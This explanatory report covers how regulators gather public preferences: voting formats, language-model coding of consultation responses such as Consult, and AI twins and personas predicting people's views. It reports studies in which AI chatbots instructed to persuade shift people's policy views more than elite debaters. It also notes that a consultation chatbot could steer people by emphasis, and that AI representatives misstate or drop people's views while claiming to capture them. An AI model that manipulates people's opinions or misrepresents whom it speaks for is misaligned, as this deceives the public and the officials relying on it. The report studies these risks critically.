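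For each donation, every participant's formula ranked the possible recipients, and the system gave each recipient points based on its place in each ranking, then added them up. Participants gave the groups different shares of the vote, on average 46% to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. When tested on past donation records, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the staff had, and no less efficiently. But the people who ate the food did not take part. Eight of the 23 participants dropped out, and those who finished spent more than four hours each.

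### The same question on another day

Fitting a formula to a person's choices assumes that those choices reflect fairly stable preferences. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions recurred across sessions, with the patients and their details reordered.

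People almost always repeated their answer when nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, but when opinions were divided they gave an answer other than their usual one about 10% to 14% of the time. In the larger experiment, only 5 of 52 people answered all six repeated questions the same way every time.

Carelessness does not seem to explain this, since people took longer over the answers that differed from their usual choice. They were least consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% to 75% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from the fitting itself, because models fitted to an artificial participant who followed a fixed rule agreed only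 88% of the time.

The samples were small and mostly American, and the participants had nothing at stake. People who live beside the lorries may hold firmer views. But the other 800 residents rate A and B almost equally, which is when people waver.

Random changes in people's scores would have little effect on a large total. If each of the 800 moved her scores for A and B up or down by one point at random, the gap between the totals would typically change by about 40, far less than B's lead of 240. Changes are more dangerous when everyone's scores move in the same direction. If a newspaper story led all 800 to give A an extra 0.4 points for a week, A would gain 320 points and win.

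Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating questions on different days when the matter is serious and the choice is difficult. The city could do this with a random sample of participants and postpone its decision if the sample's totals changed by more than the winning margin. It should also offer "no preference" as an answer, so that people who find two options equal don't have to report a preference they don't have.

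### Point budgets and quadratic voting

In a point budget, each participant divides a fixed number of points among several questions, so any points she gives to night deliveries cannot go to parking or playgrounds. How she divides them shows which questions matter most to her. She has to understand all the questions before she can divide her points sensibly, which takes more effort than scoring three options.

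With simple points, a participant loses nothing by putting them all on one question. Quadratic voting discourages this by charging n² credits for n votes on the same question. One vote costs 1 credit and two cost 4. Eight cost 64 and nine cost 81, so the ninth vote alone costs 17. With 100 credits, a participant can buy ten votes on one question or five votes on each of four questions.

Requiring the square of the number of votes in credits is meant to make that number reflect how strongly a resident cares. Each further vote takes about twice as many credits as she already has votes. If residents add votes until the next one is no longer worth the credits, someone who cares three times as much will stop at about three times as many votes. This works only if credits are worth the same to everybody, and they are not. A resident who cares only about lorries can spend all 100 credits on them,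 while a neighbour who loses just as much sleep to them but also worries about the school must divide hers. If the city asks only one question, everyone can spend the whole budget on it, and the number of votes doesn't show how strongly anyone cares.

Quadratic voting also rewards people for splitting their credits among several accounts. One account with 81 credits can buy 9 votes, but nine accounts with 9 credits each can buy 27 in total. With simple points, dividing a fixed total among accounts would gain nothing.

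An identity check can stop one person from opening nine accounts, but it can't stop two real people from cooperating to get more votes. Suppose one neighbour cares only about lorries and the other only about parking. Acting alone, each can cast ten votes on her own question. If they both agree to spend 49 credits on each question, their combined total is 14 votes per question.

### Voting on other participants' statements

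Participants can also write the options themselves. In Polis, an open-source program best known for its use in Taiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber, participants read short statements by other people and mark each one "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add their own statements but cannot reply to anyone else's. Each vote takes a few seconds, and they can stop at any time.

The data form a large table of participants and statements, with many gaps. Software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements that several groups support. Suppose there is a group of 900 people and a group of 100. In the large group 90% agree with the statement "One street is enough", as do 10% of the small group, which makes 820 people. In both groups 70% agree that "Reversing alarms should be off after 10 p.m.", which makes 700 people. One measure in Polis multiplies the groups' shares of agreement,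 giving 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the single street and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for the alarms. The statement about alarms therefore ranks higher, although fewer people support it.

This partly answers Robertson and Salehi's objection, since anyone can propose electric lorries and see whether others agree. But an "agree" vote doesn't show how strongly someone agrees, and people may agree with incompatible statements because nothing makes them choose. Vague statements do well across groups, and "The city should respect everyone's sleep" would probably get more agreement than any workable rule. Someone also has to remove abuse and duplicates, and could use this as a pretext to remove inconvenient ideas. The city can use the votes to make a better list of options to put to people, but not to choose among them.

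### Interviews by a chatbot

A chatbot could let people comment freely while giving their comments some of the structure of a questionnaire. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes this for US rulemaking. The agency's chatbot would first explain the proposed rule, citing the agency's documents for each claim. It would then help people say how the rule affects them, what they dispute, what evidence they have, which alternative they prefer and which trade-offs they would accept. It would also point them to the relevant parts of the file.

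This addresses the problem Farina and colleagues describe, because a resident could learn what a 200-page document means for her without reading all of it. Her comment would follow fixed headings, so an agency could compare it with others more easily than it could a letter. Caputo asks whether such headings would force varied concerns into preset categories, and suggests keeping free text available for those who want it.

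He also suggests that the system could help a person see when she has no relevant objection. This is risky because if the chatbot wrongly rejects a valid point, she may give up, and no official will ever know about it. She should be able to submit her comment even if the chatbot rates it as irrelevant.

The chatbot might also steer people towards the answer the agency wants without lying, by dwelling on the benefits and passing quickly over the drawbacks. Caputo would require agencies to present credible alternatives with the best arguments for them. The White House's regulatory review office or an independent body would examine samples of the chatbot's output, and a party that found a violation could sue to reverse the decision.

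A chatbot can change people's views on a policy if its operator instructs it to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Some people talked to an AI system instructed to persuade them, and others to a human persuader. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. AI raised it by about 13 points, 4.6 more than the debaters. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

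The advantage seems to come largely from volume. AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the debaters, who had received special coaching in the meantime. Making a chatbot's replies short and slow would therefore reduce the risk, but the chatbot would still be about as persuasive as a trained debater.

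Caputo's chatbot would have the opposite instructions, and the experiments did not test a neutral interviewer. But they show how much a biased or badly designed interviewer might change people's views. Thirteen points out of 100 correspond to 1.3 points on the city's scale from 0 to 10. If conversations raised A's score by that much among 200 of the other residents, A would gain 260 points and overtake B.

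The city could test whether the chatbot steers people's scores by giving a random half of the participants the chatbot and the other half a leaflet that all sides have approved. If the groups scored the options differently, someone would have to find out whether the chatbot had informed people better or pushed them. With 500 people in each half and scores that typically vary by three points, the test would easily detect a shift of one point. It would usually miss a shift of 0.3 points, which would be enough to erase B's lead if it occurred across all 800 other residents. It is therefore safer to use the chatbot only for explanations and written comments, and to have people enter their scores on a plain form before they talk to it. They could revise their scores afterwards, but the city would have both versions.

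### Matching the format to the decision

The choice depends mainly on whether the options are settled and on how many decisions the answers have to serve.

| What the regulator needs | Format |
|---|---|
| Facts and arguments that officials lack | Free comments, with a chatbot as optional help |
| New options, or proposals that opposing groups can accept | Voting on participants' statements |
| One choice among a few settled options | Scores if strength of feeling matters, a ranking if exaggeration is the greater worry |
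| A policy for many similar cases | Pairwise comparisons, with a formula that participants can inspect and correct |
| Priorities among several questions | A point budget, with strict identity checks if it is quadratic |

A regulator can use several formats in turn. For night deliveries, the city could spend a few weeks collecting comments and votes on statements, settle the list of options, and then ask people to score them. Pairwise comparisons would be excessive for a single choice among three plans, but they would suit a system that approves or refuses hundreds of delivery permits each year.

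## Sorting written comments with language models

Letters about night deliveries need sorting before an aggregation rule can use them, and officials have long done this by hand. They read a sample of the letters, list the recurring points (themes), and then go through all the letters noting which themes each one mentions, a process researchers call coding. This work takes UK officials about 75,000 working days a year, according to the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*.

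### How the tools work

Consult, a tool built by a UK government team called the Incubator for AI, gives most of this work to a language model. Its steps, mostly as DSIT's *Consult* (2025) describes them, are:

1. The model adds background to each consultation question, so that a bare "Do you agree?" makes sense on its own.
2. It labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It reads the responses in batches and lists the themes in each batch.
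4. It merges similar themes and rewords them neutrally. "Lorries ruin our sleep" might become "effect on sleep".
5. Officials edit the list by merging, splitting, adding or deleting themes.
6. The model reads every response again and assigns it the themes it mentions, with a reason for each choice. A response can have several themes or none.
7. Officials check some or all of the assignments, correct them and write the report.

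If a resident wrote that the lorries keep her awake but the bakery needs its flour, the model should assign her letter two themes, perhaps "effect on sleep" and "supplies for shops". If the officials delete "electric lorries" from the list at step 5, the model can't assign that theme to any letter at step 6, however many people asked for them.

### The Scottish consultation

The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, which was about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The government received over 2,000 responses to six open questions. Six officials divided the responses between them, reviewed the themes the tool had assigned to each, and corrected any they disagreed with. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, report that the officials left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses and that the tool's average F1 score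 was 0.76 out of 1.

F1 combines two measures. Suppose experts assign 100 labels to a set of comments, the tool also assigns 100, and 76 of them match. The tool has missed 24 of the experts' labels and wrongly added 24 of its own. Recall is the share of the experts' labels that the tool found, here 0.76. Precision is the share of the tool's labels that the experts agree with, also 0.76. The formula is

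F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which again gives 0.76. A tool could get perfect recall by giving every comment every theme, but its precision would be poor and F1 would be low.

In the Scottish evaluation, Makinson and colleagues calculated F1 for each response and then averaged the scores. A response scored 0.67 if the tool found one of its two correct themes and added no wrong ones. The officials added 1,671 labels and removed 763, so the tool missed correct themes more often than it added wrong ones.

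The officials saw the tool's answer before giving their own and may have let doubtful labels stand, so the score is probably somewhat too high. In an earlier test, two policy advisers and the tool each labelled the same responses, and a senior adviser decided the right answers. The tool chose exactly the right themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the advisers, according to DSIT.

### Why rankings can be right when individual labels are wrong

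Makinson and colleagues argue that policy makers mainly need to know which themes are most common, and that the tool's errors had a negligible effect on this. The ranking of themes can be correct even if the tool makes many errors. Suppose 400 of the city's letters mention sleep, 250 mention prices and 100 mention road safety. If the tool misses 96 of the letters about sleep and wrongly adds sleep to 96 others, it still counts 400. If the errors also balance for prices and road safety, the ranking is correct, even though the tool has made 192 errors about sleep alone.

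The tool's errors do not always cancel out. For one Scottish question, it assigned its two most common themes to 318 and 277 responses. After officials corrected its work, the counts were 250 and 329, so the tool had ranked the wrong theme first. Makinson and colleagues count this as a small difference because no theme moved more than one place. Across the six questions, themes moved about one place on average, but in four questions a single theme moved four or five places.

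A roughly correct ranking may be enough for an official deciding which subjects to investigate, but the resident can't tell from it whether the system represented her own letter correctly. Individual errors also matter if a group agent learns from the labels, especially when the errors are biased. For example, if the tool often missed complaints about sleep, an agent for the street's residents would underestimate how much they care about it.

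The tool was particularly bad at identifying points outside its list. It labelled responses "Other" only 47 times, while the officials used the label 793 times. In about a third of the cases where the officials added "Other", they also removed the label "No reason given", because the tool had missed a reason the person gave. The officials used "Other" by mistake in some cases. But they later concluded that most of the missing points had been in the longer list of themes that the model first produced, and that they should have changed that list less.

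### Larger consultations

The Scottish officials checked every response, which becomes impractical as the number of responses grows. In 2025 an independent commission on the water industry in England and Wales received over 50,000 responses. Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. At the typical Scottish speed of 23 seconds per check, 22 hours would be enough for about 3,400 responses, or 7% of the total.

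Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of experts, who scored 0.74 against each other. The government also says that the tool agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This second comparison is unfair to the experts, because the tool could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

Most of the 50,000 responses came through campaigns. The Independent Water Commission (2025) reports only 1,605 responses through the official online form, compared with 28,458 through one joint campaign by 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage. Policy experts individually read the long documents that water companies, regulators and environmental groups sent outside the questionnaire. This was sensible, since a 60-page technical submission does not fit into a list of themes. However, people who filled in the form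 had no guarantee of a human reader, unlike organisations with the staff to write such documents.

Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes the most extensive test of Consult, in which 125 people checked 87,738 responses about a reform of disability benefits. Agreement between Consult and a single reviewer scored 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. The evaluation concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

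But according to the evaluation, the reviewers started from the tool's labels, which makes the comparison misleading. Suppose two reviewers each change a different fifth of the labels. Each agrees with the tool on 80% of them, but they agree with each other on only 60%. The tool then looks more reliable than the reviewers, even if every correction was right and 40% of its labels were wrong. The two scores also came from different sets of responses, and experts commented on the list of themes between the two measurements. For a fair comparison, people would have to label the responses without seeing the tool's labels.

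### The Consultation Analysis Tool

The UK Department for Transport developed its own tool with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and did test it this way. Its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes running Gemini models several times over the same responses. The tool shuffles the responses before each search for themes, because a model may attend less to some parts of a long text. When it assigns themes to responses, it keeps a label only if a majority of the models agree on it.

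A majority vote reduces errors when the models make them independently. If three models were each wrong 20% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 10% of the time. But models often misclassify the same comments. If all three classify a sarcastic "What a lovely way to wake up" as praise for the lorries, the majority vote will be wrong too.

In the blind test, people and the tool separately labelled about 9,100 responses to 11 questions. F1 averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 across questions. Recall was 0.90 and precision 0.71, so the tool was more likely to add unwanted labels than to miss correct ones. In live use, where researchers corrected the tool's labels, F1 was 0.93. Researchers had seen the tool's answers, but the questions were also different, which may explain part of the gap. Google, whose models the tool uses, advertises "up to 90% accuracy (various measures used)".

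The evaluation also reports that the tool and people agreed on 93% of decisions in the blind test. That sounds better than it is, because most themes don't apply to most responses. If a list has 20 themes and a letter mentions one of them, a tool that assigned no themes would be right about the other 19 and score 95%.

The tool compared better with trained crowd-workers than with the department's researchers. For eight of the ten questions that allowed a comparison, crowd-workers supplied the human labels, and the tool agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. On one question, two of the department's researchers had labelled responses without the tool. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77 out of 1, while the tool's agreement with the human labels was 0.60. This comparison used 50 responses, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

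Finding the themes was harder than assigning them to responses. Without human help, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes people had identified, and half of the themes it proposed did not match any of these. Some of the unmatched themes may have been real points that people had overlooked. In normal use, officials read a random sample of responses and correct the tool's list before the tool assigns themes.

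The tool gives a margin of error for how common each theme is, but this covers only the variation between samples of responses. The margin would stay narrow even if the models misread every sarcastic letter in the same way. The department had also hoped to use the models' confidence scores to detect mistakes, but the scores indicated near certainty for every label tested, including the wrong ones.

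### Accuracy for different groups

Language models might interpret some people's writing less accurately than others', for example because it contains slang or imperfect English. The Department for Transport tested this on three questions answered by about 1,200 people and found no evidence that the tool was systematically less accurate for any group it could examine. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reported the opposite, apparently by misreading a sentence about what the department had tested. The few statistically significant differences in the department's test favoured people of Asian and mixed ethnicity, by less than three percentage points.

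This evidence is reassuring but limited. The participants came from an online research platform, so they probably wrote better English and were more at ease with computers than many people who answer consultations. Only seven had no formal qualifications and only 11 were 70 or older, too few to analyse either group. For people whose main language was not English, the result is compatible with the tool being anywhere from about five points less accurate to three points more accurate. The test also did not cover the first step, where the tool could leave a group's concerns off the list.

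The benefits evaluation compared results from both steps by disability status. F1 was 0.819 for people who reported a disability and 0.815 for those who did not. Reviewers marked 4.4% of responses from each of these groups as raising a point not on the list, and 5.8% of responses from people who preferred not to say whether they had a disability.

### US agencies and SweetREX

US agencies have published much less about accuracy. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses its tool to classify each commenter as for, against or neutral on a proposed rule, and the US Department of Transportation uses AI to categorise comments and detect their sentiment, as the Society of Environmental Journalists notes.

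Labelling a comment "opposes" does not show why the writer objects. If a city proposed to spread lorry traffic across five streets, a resident who wanted a complete ban and a haulier who wanted no limits would both oppose the plan. Counting their comments together would suggest a united opposition, although any change that satisfied one would anger the other.

The boldest claims concern SweetREX, the tool for finding regulations to rescind. According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a presentation to the housing department estimated that SweetREX could analyse and review more than 100,000 comments in 2.4 hours, compared with about 36 hours for staff, and cut the time for making a rule by at least 90%. But 36 hours would give staff only about 1.3 seconds per comment, which is too little time to read one. A former Labor Department official told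 FedScoop that the estimate was "wildly incorrect" and that the work often took weeks even on urgent rules.

If staff do take longer, the tool would save more time than the presentation claimed, but only if its analysis is good enough to use. FedScoop reports no figures on accuracy. The housing department did not say whether it had deployed the tool, and its public list of AI uses does not include the tool.

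### What coding leaves out

Labelling comments loses information even when the tool makes no mistakes. Suppose a nurse writes, "I could accept five streets if the lorries switched off their reversing alarms. I measured 78 decibels at my window on 14 nights, and I've started making mistakes at work." The tool correctly assigns "noise" and "effect on sleep". These labels leave out her evidence, her condition for accepting option B and how badly the noise affects her. A neighbour who wrote "bit noisy sometimes, woke me once" would get the same two labels.

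Rare arguments can also be missed. The Department for Transport advises officials on how many responses to read when they check the list of themes. In its example of 5,000 responses and 15 themes, reading 120 responses should be enough to see every theme that appears in at least 5% of the full set. An argument that only one person makes has a 2.4% chance of being in that sample. Yet it may matter most, for instance if a fire officer points out that parked lorries would block the only route for fire engines.

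The department's tool therefore also looks for rare points that could matter for policy, which the department calls "golden insights". In the live pilots, about 90% of the golden insights on the officials' final lists came from the tool. This figure does not show how many rare points the tool and the officials both missed, because nobody read all the responses to the largest consultations.

Theme counts do not measure public opinion either, because people choose whether to respond. The department's guidance therefore recommends phrases such as "a dominant view was" over exact percentages. An automated regulatory system should use themes to find the relevant comments and keep the full text attached, so that officials can look up the nurse's measurements before they decide.

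### Checking the coding

The city can check the tool against a sample of comments that people code by hand before they see the tool's answers. If the tool made mistakes in a quarter of all comments, a random sample of 400 would estimate that share to within about four percentage points. Two people should code each comment separately, so the city knows how often people disagree with each other. The city should report errors for each theme as well as in total, because errors tend to cluster in particular themes. On the Scottish question where the top two themes changed places, one theme accounted for 84 of the 148 labels that officials removed.

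Comparing error rates between groups requires many more comments. The city would have to check about 1,250 from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the tool mislabels 30% of one group's comments and 25% of the other's. An easier test is to rewrite comments in simple or faulty English and see whether their labels change. This isolates the effect of language and requires no personal data, but it does not show whether the tool accurately labels comments on the subjects that different groups choose to write about.

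People should also read the comments that received no theme or the label "No reason given". In Scotland the tool used that label 1,086 times. Checking all of these comments at 23 seconds each would take about seven hours, and would probably uncover more overlooked arguments than spending the same time on comments chosen at random.

The city should publish the results of these checks, the list of themes, and a record of how officials changed the list. Stokel-Walker's *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2026) quotes Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, a British research group on Parliament. She wants people to check the themes and sentiment, and she wants rules on when governments must declare that they have used AI.

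### Showing participants how their comments were coded

The person who wrote a comment knows best what it meant, but none of the tools described here lets participants see how it coded their comments and correct the result. The public does not use Consult, and only officials can edit its labels. It has no appeals process, on the grounds that it makes no decisions. Anyone with a complaint has to go to the department that ran the consultation.

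The closest example is a public research dashboard. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 4,322 submissions on the European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act. The model assigned 15,368 topic labels and had to support each one with an exact quotation from the submission. Readers can check each label against its quotation, which makes invented labels easy to spot. They can't find points the model missed this way, because those points have no label or quotation.

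The city could send each participant a private link to her comment once the list of themes is final. The page would show the assigned themes, the words that led to each one, and the full list, so that she could see what was missing. She could confirm the assigned themes, add or remove themes, or write that her point is not on the list. If she agreed only on a condition, she could enter the condition separately.

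Some participants would use the page to add every theme that helped their side. The city could accept additions that the original comment supports and record anything else as a new comment. An official would have to review the disputed cases, and the system should keep the old coding next to the new one. The review would also catch some comments written to mislead the model.

Many people would never open the link, so the city could not treat silence as agreement. Those who replied would not be typical, so the city would still need its random sample to estimate the error rate. But a participant who opened the link could check whether the system had represented her own comment correctly, which she could not learn from an average score.

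## Using AI models to stand in for people and groups

Even a perfectly coded comment covers only what its author wrote about. Suppose all thousand people in the delivery example have scored options A, B and C, and a haulier then offers to run electric lorries on the five streets. Nobody has scored this new option, D. The city could ask everyone again or use a preference model to predict their scores.

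The same need arises when the system that Hofweber and colleagues propose repeats its calculation because the facts have changed. If participants scored B when it meant ten lorries a night on each street, and the number later doubles, adding up the old scores gives the old answer, so the system needs a prediction of how people would score B now. A formula fitted to pairwise choices can predict the effect of changing a quality it includes, such as the number of lorries, but not the effect of quieter engines if nobody asked about them. A language model can take as input any option described in words. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), for example, uses language models supplied with survey data to simulate how adults with different skills judge Canada's national AI strategy.

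### Twins, personas and group agents

A digital twin is a model of one real person, built from that person's own answers or statements. A persona is a short demographic description that a language model is told to imitate, such as "a 45-year-old tenant with a degree". Two neighbours with the same demographics therefore get the same persona, even if noise wakes only one of them. A group agent represents many people at once, such as everyone who lives on a particular street.

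There are two common ways to build a twin. The simpler one is to put the person's answers into the prompt and ask the language model to respond as that person would. The other is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on many people's answers and changes its internal settings.

To test a twin (an AI model that stands in for a particular person), researchers hide some of the person's answers, have the twin predict them, and count the matches. They also ask the person the same questions again after a week or two. If she repeats only 80% of her own answers, it isn't reasonable to expect the twin to match 100%.

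### How well twins predict survey answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested this with 1,052 US adults. Each talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer about their life and views, then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They answered it again two weeks later. The original result from 2024 was that twins built from the interviews predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as people repeated them. Park and colleagues have since rerun the test with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5:

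| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Persona (demographic facts only) | 60.4% |
| Twin built from the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin built from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The persona did barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. The figure of 85% also sounds more impressive than it is, because always guessing the most common answer would score about 75% on the same measure (in the table, 59.3 is 75% of 79.5). A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that guess and the person's own consistency a twin closes. The interview twin closes half of it and the combined twin two thirds.

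Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much worse results with twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to hiring algorithms, they asked these people and their twins the same questions. On the city's scale from 0 to 10, the average error would be about 2.5 points for both twins and personas, 2.7 for a language model that knew nothing about the person, and 3.7 for random answers. The 500 answers helped somewhat in telling people apart. The correlation between predicted and real answers was 0.20 for twins and 0.15 for personas, where 1 would be perfect.

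Many of the twins' individual errors did not cancel out, so they would affect the city's total. The twins' average answer typically differed from the real average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about ten people would have been similarly accurate. If scores for deliveries have a standard deviation of three points, the twins' average for an option would typically be wrong by about one point, which is more than B's lead over A of 0.24 points per person. Some of this error would disappear from the comparison if the twins overrated every option equally, but the city couldn't count on that.

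Peng and colleagues found that their twins resembled the uninformed language model more than the people they represented. In the newer test by Park and colleagues, the combined twins agreed with the people they represented 73% of the time and with the uninformed model 64% of the time. The two studies used different models and material, which may partly explain why their results differ.

A twin's accuracy probably also depends on what the questions are about. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated the interview, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring about four in ten more. In games played for real money, where a life story reveals less, the twins predicted people's choices no better than the average choice did. A twin built from a resident's views on noise and traffic might therefore predict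 her score for electric lorries reasonably well, while one built from a general interview might not. Neither study tested a local rule of this kind.

Three of the researchers on the Park study co-founded a company that develops such simulations. They did so after collecting the data and running the first analyses but before the revision, so an independent replication of the newer figures would be valuable.

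### Predicting choices between policies

In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested whether language models could predict people's policy choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six models on the choices of half the volunteers. The models then acted as personas rather than twins, predicting the other half's choices from facts such as age, education, city and political leaning.

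The best model predicted 77% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. It also did better than the assumption that everyone prefers the proposals of their own side's candidate. When left-wing participants chose a proposal from Lula's programme, that assumption was right 71% of the time, and the best model about 15 percentage points more often.

The predictions were most useful when few people had answered. Answers from a random 5% of the 267 volunteers, about 13 people, reproduced only about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were among the whole group. Adding predicted choices for some of the others raised this to about 75%. When a quarter of the volunteers had answered, adding predictions raised the figure by only 7 to 10 percentage points. Such a model could help a city that had heard from only 13 people, but hearing from another 50 would help more.

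These models are now several generations old, and the volunteers were not a representative sample of Brazilians. All six models predicted liberals' preferences more accurately than conservatives', and graduates' more accurately than non-graduates'. Reversing the order of the two proposals also changed some models' answers in more than 30% of cases. Gudiño and colleagues conclude that language models are not ready for full use in such a system.

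### Standing in for someone in a discussion

A model could also take part in a discussion for an absent participant. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used records of small British groups discussing political questions. Each participant wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a group statement, the participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned models to write the criticism that a given participant would have written.

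They argue that a good representative need not copy a person's words, as long as the group ends up with an equally acceptable result. Statements revised in response to the fine-tuned models' criticisms scored about as well as those revised in response to people's real criticisms, even when models replaced everyone in the group. However, the scores were another AI model's estimates of how acceptable the statements were, not ratings from the participants.

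A representative can also pass this test while misstating a person's view, if that view would have had no influence anyway, so a pass doesn't show her that the system represented her accurately. One participant wrote that a wealth tax should not be so severe that rich people leave the country. The larger model kept this condition, but the smaller fine-tuned model left it out, writing that the draft "captures the nuances of the issue well". Yet when Jarrett and colleagues replaced only one person's criticism, a second AI judge found little difference between good and bad replacements, probably because the mediator tended to ignore unusual criticisms.

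Jarrett and colleagues built their AI representatives for simulations, such as testing a procedure before real people use it. They say they do not advocate using them to replace human accountability.

### How the predictions go wrong

**Lost minority views and invented certainty.** The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, built an AI twin for each of several thousand people who had answered its surveys. Its report *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) found that 98% of the twins said China gains more than the United States from trade between them, compared with 42% of the people. Another 24% of the people said both gain equally, and 19% were not sure. The minority views and most of the doubt were therefore missing from the twins' answers. A resident who has never thought about electric lorries may have no score for them yet, but her twin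 will produce one, perhaps with a plausible reason. Peng and colleagues also found that twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly when people did not, so a twin may judge a plan using facts the resident doesn't know.

Personas stereotype people by exaggerating how well political ideology predicts their attitudes. In the newer test by Park and colleagues, the average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for people, 0.57 for personas and 0.38 for combined twins. Similarly, a persona of a lorry driver would probably favour night deliveries even if the real driver lived on the affected street and slept badly.

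Twins can be less accurate for some groups than for others. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's twins were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. The twins Peng and colleagues used were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education. Richer material may reduce such differences. In the Park study, the gap between education groups fell from 6.9 percentage points with personas to 2.7 with combined twins. But only 2.3% of that sample had not finished high school, far below the target of 10.6%, so the study provides little evidence about people with the least schooling.

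In the Peng study, the digital twins' answers were more favourable to government regulation of fees and surcharges than those of the people they modelled, and showed more willingness to pay taxes for health care. A regulator that relied on these twins could overestimate public support for its plans.

*Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that Americans' approval of President Trump's performance fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April. Pew's "twins", AI models of individual people, put approval at 46% both times, mainly because they missed a decline among Republicans. This is a serious problem for the design of Hofweber and colleagues, in which the system should notify the regulator when the public's values change, because twins built from people's old answers may miss the change.

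Pew Research Center ran one survey with both GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the two models got different questions right (*Appendix B*, 2026). If a city switched from one model to another, its recommendation could change even though no resident had changed their mind. The city should record which version it used and keep a set of people's real answers to test any new version against before switching.

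Pew also has a stake in this question, because its work depends on interviewing people. But it published comparisons with real answers that anyone can inspect, and it found largely the same failures as the university studies did.

### What one agent per group can hide

Hofweber and colleagues argue that using a separate agent for each stakeholder group would make it explicit how preferences entered a recommendation. The delivery scores show a problem with this approach that would remain even if every agent described its group's average perfectly.

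Suppose one agent represents all 900 residents. Their average scores are 5.3 for A, 5.8 for B and 6.0 for C, so the agent puts the ban first and the single street last. But 800 of them rank the options in the opposite order. Their preferences are weak, so the 100 people on the affected street outweigh them in the average. If the agent adopted the majority's ranking instead, it would not reflect the preferences of those 100 people, because one list of scores cannot describe both groups.

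The way the city draws the groups can also decide the outcome. Suppose each group gets one agent, each agent reports its group's average scores, and the system adds them up:

| Groups with one agent each | A: one street | B: five streets | C: ban | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All residents; delivery workers and shopkeepers | 15.3 | 13.8 | 6.0 | A |
| Residents of the street; other residents; delivery workers and shopkeepers | 16.0 | 19.8 | 15.5 | B |
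| Residents of the street; everyone else | 6.4 | 12.0 | 14.9 | C |

As with the decision on who may take part, whoever draws the groups could determine which rule wins without changing anyone's scores. If the system multiplied each average by the number of people in the group, B would win every time, but this works only when the agents report accurate averages. Weights other than size can also be defended. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the public should help decide how much weight each stakeholder group gets, for example through a citizens' council advised by experts. It also accepts that formal models cannot replace the work of finding and involving marginalised people.

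Some people belong to two groups. A shopkeeper who lives above her shop on the affected street might give A 2 points, B 9 and C 1, because she wants deliveries but not all of them outside her window. If the city adds her to both groups, her scores count twice. If she has to choose one, the city misses the conflict between her interests as a shopkeeper and as a resident. If it gives her half a place in each, she counts once, but both agents may treat her as an exception and let the group average hide her preferences, even though she may know better than anyone what compromise would work.

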